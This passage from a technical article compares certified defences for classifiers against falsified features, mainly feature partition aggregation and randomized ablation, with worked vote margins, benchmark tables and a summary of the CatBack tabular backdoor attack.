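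They also certify that the correct label stays among the three most frequent ones. On ImageNet, they could certify this for 69.2% of the images when an attacker could change five pixels. Converting an existing ℓ₂ certificate into a number of pixels gave only 9.0%, so proving robustness to k changed features directly can work much better than deriving it from an ℓ₂ guarantee.

### The difficulty with few columns

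For a single changed feature, Δ is e/d, the fraction of features that each copy keeps. The attacker can influence more copies as this fraction grows. The first two datasets below are from Hammoudeh and Lowd's experiments, with the settings that gave ablation its best results. Weather is a table used to predict temperatures. The Adult rows apply the formula to a table with 14 columns.

| Data | Features | Kept | Changed | Δ | Share needed |
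|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 15 | 10 | 0.14 | above 0.64 |
| Weather | 128 | 45 | 1 | 0.35 | above 0.85 |
| Weather | 128 | 45 | 2 | 0.58 | impossible |
| Adult | 14 | 3 | 2 | 0.40 | above 0.90 |
| Adult | 14 | 3 | 3 | 0.55 | impossible |

When each copy keeps 45 of the 128 weather columns, two false columns affect more than half of the copies, so no prediction can be certified against two false columns, however good the base classifier is.

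One remedy is to keep fewer columns, but this gives the base classifier less information. On CIFAR-10, ablation was 64.7% accurate with only 15 visible pixels, 1.5% of the image. Scattered pixels still show roughly which colours are where. Keeping the same fraction of the weather table would leave two columns, and even with six, ablation predicted fewer than half of the temperatures correctly.

Both the number of columns and their redundancy matter. If all 128 columns contained readings from thermometers in the same room, any two would be enough to estimate its temperature, and it would be easy to certify a prediction against many false columns. Ablation is difficult on tables with few columns that each contribute something the others don't.

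### One vote for each group of columns

Hammoudeh and Lowd's method, feature partition aggregation, assigns each of the d columns to one of T fixed groups instead of hiding columns at random. It trains a separate submodel on each group. Each submodel votes for a label using only its own columns, and the method returns the label with the most votes.

A false value in one column can change only one vote, because only one submodel uses that column. In the worst case, the vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the gap between them by two. If the winner has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂, the prediction therefore withstands changes to

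r = (v₁ − v₂ − t) / 2, rounded down,

columns. Here t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the winner. The method settles ties by a fixed order of the labels.

Suppose 21 submodels assess a loan application and vote 15 to 6 for "will default". The gap is 9, so the prediction withstands 4 false columns. Four changed votes would leave the result at 11 to 10, and a fifth changed vote would reverse it. If 20 submodels vote 14 to 6, four changed votes produce a tie, so the guarantee is 4 if "will default" wins ties and 3 if it doesn't.

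This guarantee doesn't involve sampling, so it holds with certainty. It also needs only T predictions, and the submodels can be of any type, including decision trees. Ablation generally can't use trees because it needs models that can be trained on partly hidden inputs.

The argument also works if one source fills several columns, as long as those columns are all in the same group. Corrupting the source then changes only one vote, so the guarantee can be stated as a number of sources. Likewise, a change of category changes only one vote if the bank keeps the column's one-hot positions in the same group. A bank can also group income with the debt-to-income ratio, so that one false income changes only one vote, not two.

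With more than two labels, plurality voting ignores which of the top two labels is preferred by submodels that voted for neither. Run-off voting uses these preferences by having all submodels choose between the top two in a second round. Suppose 20 submodels give A nine votes, B six and C five, ties go to A, and every submodel that voted for B or C ranks A second. Under plurality voting, A withstands only one changed vote, because two would put B ahead by 8 to 7. Under run-off voting, A wins the second round against B by 14 to 6. An attacker needs three changed votes to remove A from the top two (leaving A with six and B and C with seven each), so the guarantee rises to two. In general, the guarantee is the smaller of the number of changes A withstands before losing the second round and the number it withstands before failing to reach that round. With only two labels, run-off and plurality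 voting are the same.

### A sensor that feeds every row

In the sensor network described earlier, an attacker who controls one sensor can falsify that sensor's column in both the training data and new rows.

Ablation doesn't protect against this attacker, because its proof assumes that the base classifier stays the same, and false training data can change it. Defences against poisoning don't help much either. They typically divide the training rows among several models, so that one bad row affects only one vote. But their guarantees usually cover changes to less than 1% of the rows, and this attacker alters all of them.

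Hammoudeh and Lowd's method is the counterpart of those defences, since it divides the columns of the training data instead of its rows. The submodel that uses the compromised sensor may learn complete nonsense, but the other submodels never see that column. Let A be the set of columns that the attacker changes in the training data and B the set of columns that they change in the row to be classified. The prediction stays the same whenever

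number of columns in A or B (or both) ≤ r

A column that the attacker corrupts in both the training data and the new row counts only once. With r = 4, an attacker could falsify sensors 1, 2 and 3 in the training data and sensors 3 and 4 in the new row without changing the prediction. The same guarantee therefore covers poisoning, evasion and backdoor attacks.

The submodels' training has to be deterministic, so that the same data always produce the same model. Otherwise retraining alone could change a vote. The groups also have to stay separate during data preparation. If the operator deletes every training row that contains an extreme value, an attacker could write extreme values into one column to choose which rows disappear from every submodel's training data. The proof holds only if each submodel cleans its own columns separately.

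The guarantee also assumes that the training labels are correct. All submodels learn from the same labels, so a single false label could in theory change every vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe two extensions for attackers who can change labels. One divides both the training rows and the columns among the submodels. The other gives each submodel its columns from all the rows but only some of the labels. In both, a false label affects only one submodel, and the guarantee holds up to a certain total of false labels and changed columns. But each submodel learns from fewer labels, so its votes may be less accurate.

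### A backdoor in categorical columns

Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, show what a backdoor attack on mixed columns can look like. Most earlier backdoors for tables used only numeric columns, because it is hard to optimise a change of category. CatBack first turns each category into a number:

(c_max − c) / (c_max − 1)

Here c is the category's count in its column, and c_max is the count of the most common category. Suppose a table of 1,000 applicants contains 601 permanent contracts, 241 temporary ones, 121 self-employed people and 37 unemployed. Their codes are 0, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.94. If two categories are equally common, a small offset keeps their codes distinct, so the attacker can always convert a code back to its category.

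The attacker then trains a model on the converted table and selects rows that have a different label but that the model almost classifies as the target. Next, they use gradients to optimise the trigger, a single list of changes, one per column, that pushes these rows towards the target label. The attacker adds the trigger to some of the training rows, gives those rows the target label, and converts the codes back into categories, so the victim receives what looks like an ordinary table.

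The same trigger can produce different values in different rows. If it adds 0.2 to the contract column, "temporary" becomes "self-employed". "Self-employed" would become 1.0, which is above the highest code in the column, so the attack reduces it to 0.94, the code for "unemployed". A defender who looks for a suspicious value shared by all poisoned rows may not find one.

Tajalli and colleagues tested the attack on five datasets and four types of model, including boosted trees, and reported success rates close to 100% in most cases. Two of the four defences they tried, Neural Cleanse and Beatrix, detected none of the attacks. A third, Spectral Signatures, missed over 78% even in the setting least favourable to the attacker.

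Such results are a good reason to want a proof instead of a detector, but feature partition aggregation wouldn't necessarily stop CatBack. The trigger can change every column, which could affect every vote. The attack also changes training labels, which the basic guarantee doesn't cover. The extensions for false labels wouldn't help much, because poisoning just 0.1% of 100,000 rows means changing 100 labels, while a vote among 21 submodels can withstand at most 10 changes. The guarantee would cover a version of the attack that changed only a few columns and no labels.

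### Ablation and partitioning compared

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared the two methods on two image datasets and two tables. A prediction counts as correct for Weather if it is within 3 °C of the true temperature, and for Ames, a table of house sales, if it is within 15% of the true price.

Voting can be extended to numeric predictions by taking the median of the submodels' predictions. Suppose the true temperature is 10 °C, and of 21 submodels, 2 predict less than 7 °C and 4 predict more than 13 °C. The median exceeds 13 °C only if at least 11 predictions do, so an attacker would have to push 7 more predictions above 13 °C. To bring the median below 7 °C, the attacker would have to push 9 more below 7 °C. The median therefore stays within 3 °C of the true value after changes to any 6 columns.

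The table below compares median certified robustness, which counts each wrong prediction as minus infinity. A median of 4 means at least half of all test predictions are correct and withstand changes to any four features. The figures for ablation use Jia and colleagues' analysis.

| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Weather | Ames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 1,024 | 784 | 128 | 352 |
| Median certificate, ablation | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
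| Median certificate, partitioning | 13 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Accuracy, ablation | 64.7% | 93.1% | 75.2% | 67.2% |
| Accuracy, partitioning | 62.4% | 87.2% | 76.1% | 65.5% |
| Accuracy, partitioning with fewer submodels | 75.0% | 96.1% | 85.3% | 84.6% |
| Time per certificate, ablation | 5.4 s | 0.68 s | 0.31 s | 0.38 s |
| Time per certificate, partitioning | 7.3 ms | 2.9 ms | 0.10 ms | 0.35 ms |

In the row for fewer submodels, partitioning is more accurate than ablation on all four datasets, and its median certificate is at least as large. On the image datasets, its larger median certificates come from run-off voting. With plurality voting, its median was 11 for CIFAR-10 and 9 for MNIST, where ablation's was 10.

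Hammoudeh and Lowd's statement that the protection of training data comes "essentially for free" is fair in comparison with ablation, but not with an unprotected model. A single model that used all the features was 95.4% accurate on CIFAR-10, 92.6% on Weather and 88.1% on Ames. With the largest certificates, accuracy was 33, 17 and 23 percentage points lower.

The comparison on tables also isn't quite even, because partitioning used boosted decision trees and ablation used linear models. When Hammoudeh and Lowd gave partitioning linear submodels too, its median certificate fell from 4 to 3 on Weather and from 3 to 2 on Ames, but was still larger than ablation's 1. Accuracy was about the same as ablation's, at 76.2% on Weather and 66.6% on Ames. So the trees account for only part of the advantage on tables.

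Partitioning has the rest of its advantage despite a slightly stricter condition on the votes. With two labels, it certifies k columns if the winner's share of the votes is at least 1/2 + k/T (ignoring ties). Ablation requires a share of more than 1/2 + Δ, where Δ is at most k·e/d. If each ablated copy shows as many columns as a submodel uses, e/d is about 1/T, so ablation's condition is slightly easier to meet. For four weather columns, the required share is 0.69 with 21 submodels and 0.68 with ablation that leaves six columns visible.

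The two methods differ in the quality of their votes. Ablation's base classifier must handle any combination of visible columns, whereas each submodel always uses the same ones and can specialise in them. On Weather, ablation with six visible columns was 47.3% accurate, while partitioning with 21 linear submodels, each using about six columns, was 67.1% accurate. On CIFAR-10, where one scattered set of pixels is much like another, the two methods were almost equally accurate with about ten pixels per vote (61.7% and 63.6%).

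A linear model may be a poor choice for ablation, because it can't change the weight it gives to one column when another is hidden. A neural network could, and might do better on tables. The experiments don't test ablation with a neural network on tables, so they don't show how much ablation itself contributes to the small certificates.

The original Ames data describe each house by about 80 characteristics, so many of the 352 features are presumably positions from encoded categories. If so, a guarantee for three features covers only one change of category and one numeric change. Assigning whole characteristics to the submodels would give a guarantee that is easier to interpret.

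On images, the guarantee for scattered pixels also covers patches. With 180 submodels, partitioning certified 41.6% of CIFAR-10 predictions against changes to any 24 pixels. BagCert, a defence designed for patches, certified between 43.1% and 60.2% against rectangles of 24 pixels, depending on their shape. Another patch defence certified between 0% and 72.7%. Partitioning certifies fewer predictions than these defences at their best, but its guarantee holds for patches of any shape and number, and also for corrupted training images.

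### Information lost between the groups

More submodels make larger certificates possible, but each one then has fewer columns to learn from. Hammoudeh and Lowd's results with boosted trees show the effect on both tables:

| Submodels | Weather: accuracy | Weather: median certificate | Ames: accuracy | Ames: median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 0 | 88.1% | 0 |
| 5 | 85.3% | 2 | 84.6% | 1 |
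| 11 | 82.5% | 3 | 78.5% | 2 |
| 21 | 76.1% | 4 | 65.5% | 3 |
| 31 | 67.1% | 3 | 57.7% | 2 |
| 51 | 55.3% | 1 | 47.1% | none |

With five submodels, the largest possible certificate is 2, which requires all five to be right. At least half of the Weather predictions reached it. Beyond 21 submodels, having more votes no longer makes up for the lower quality of the votes. With 51, more than half of the Ames predictions were wrong, so the median certificate was minus infinity.

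Part of the loss comes from separating columns that are informative only in combination. A debt of $12,000 is easy to repay on an income of $90,000 and very hard on an income of $10,000. If debt and income are in different groups, no submodel can use their ratio, and adding up the votes afterwards doesn't recover it. A bank could put both columns in one group, but doing this for every important combination would leave it with a few large groups. It could then certify robustness to changes in only a few columns.

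The number of columns also limits the method. The loan application has five, so it allows at most five one-column submodels, and even a unanimous vote withstands only two false entries. With the 14 columns of Adult, a vote can withstand at most seven false entries, and only if every column predicts the correct label by itself.

For images, it helps to choose the groups deliberately. Hammoudeh and Lowd assign every T-th pixel to the same submodel, so each submodel receives a coarse version of the whole picture. Compared with random groups, this raised the share of certified predictions by up to 15.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11.9 on MNIST. On the tabular datasets, they found no consistent advantage over random groups. Columns have no spatial layout to guide the grouping, so one would need to know which columns to group together.

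They also tried overlapping groups, where several submodels share each column. This preserves more combinations, but a false column then affects several votes, and computing the exact guarantee becomes NP-hard. They used a lower bound instead, and the gains were small. For 11 groups on Weather, the share of predictions certified against one false column rose from 78.9% to 80.7%, but the share certified against five fell from 19.4% to 17.5%.

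Newer methods that hide parts of the input have the same problem with combinations. MMCert (Wang and colleagues, 2024) is for models that take several kinds of input, such as a text and an image. It runs the model on random parts of each input and combines the predictions by vote. Its guarantee holds as long as the attacker changes no more than a set number of elements in each kind of input. Delattre and colleagues, whose own certificate covers combined categorical and numeric changes, tested a similar method on internet memes whose text and image were harmless separately but hateful together. The method certified none of them, whatever share of the input it kept, because the model no longer recognised the combination as hateful once enough of either part was hidden.

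### Exact checks for decision trees

A bank that already uses decision trees may not want to split its columns. It can try to certify the existing model instead, which is easier with trees because they only compare each number with fixed thresholds. All values between two neighbouring thresholds therefore lead to the same answer. If the trees contain 50 thresholds for income, only 51 ranges matter, even if an attacker can enter any income from zero to a billion.

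Suppose a model uses 14 columns with 50 thresholds each. The number of altered rows to check is then:

| Changed columns | Sets of columns | Rows to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 700 |
| 2 | 91 | 227,500 |
| 3 | 364 | 45.5 million |
| 5 | 2,002 | about 6 × 10¹¹ |

If an attacker can change only one or two columns, a program can check every possibility, trying each range of values in a numeric column and each category in a categorical one. It either finds an altered row that the model labels differently or proves that none exists. The check doesn't change the model, so accuracy stays the same.

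The number of rows grows too quickly for this to work with large budgets, as expected for an NP-hard problem. A method that Calzavara and colleagues published in 2021 lies between exact checking and voting. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, it also bases its guarantees on dividing the columns among decision trees, but it handles only two labels. Its certification is NP-complete in the worst case, and each trained model is certified for a single budget. A bank that wants guarantees for one, two and three false columns might therefore have to train three models, whereas feature partition aggregation derives the guarantee for each prediction directly from the vote.

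An exact check can prove only as much robustness as the model has. If a bank's trees rely heavily on income, the check will find many applicants whose label can be flipped by changing that one column, and the bank will have to train a different model or verify incomes. The check also takes the finished trees as given, so it doesn't cover false training data. This may not matter when an applicant lies on a form, but if a compromised sensor has been adding false values to the training data for years, the guarantee has to cover training as well.
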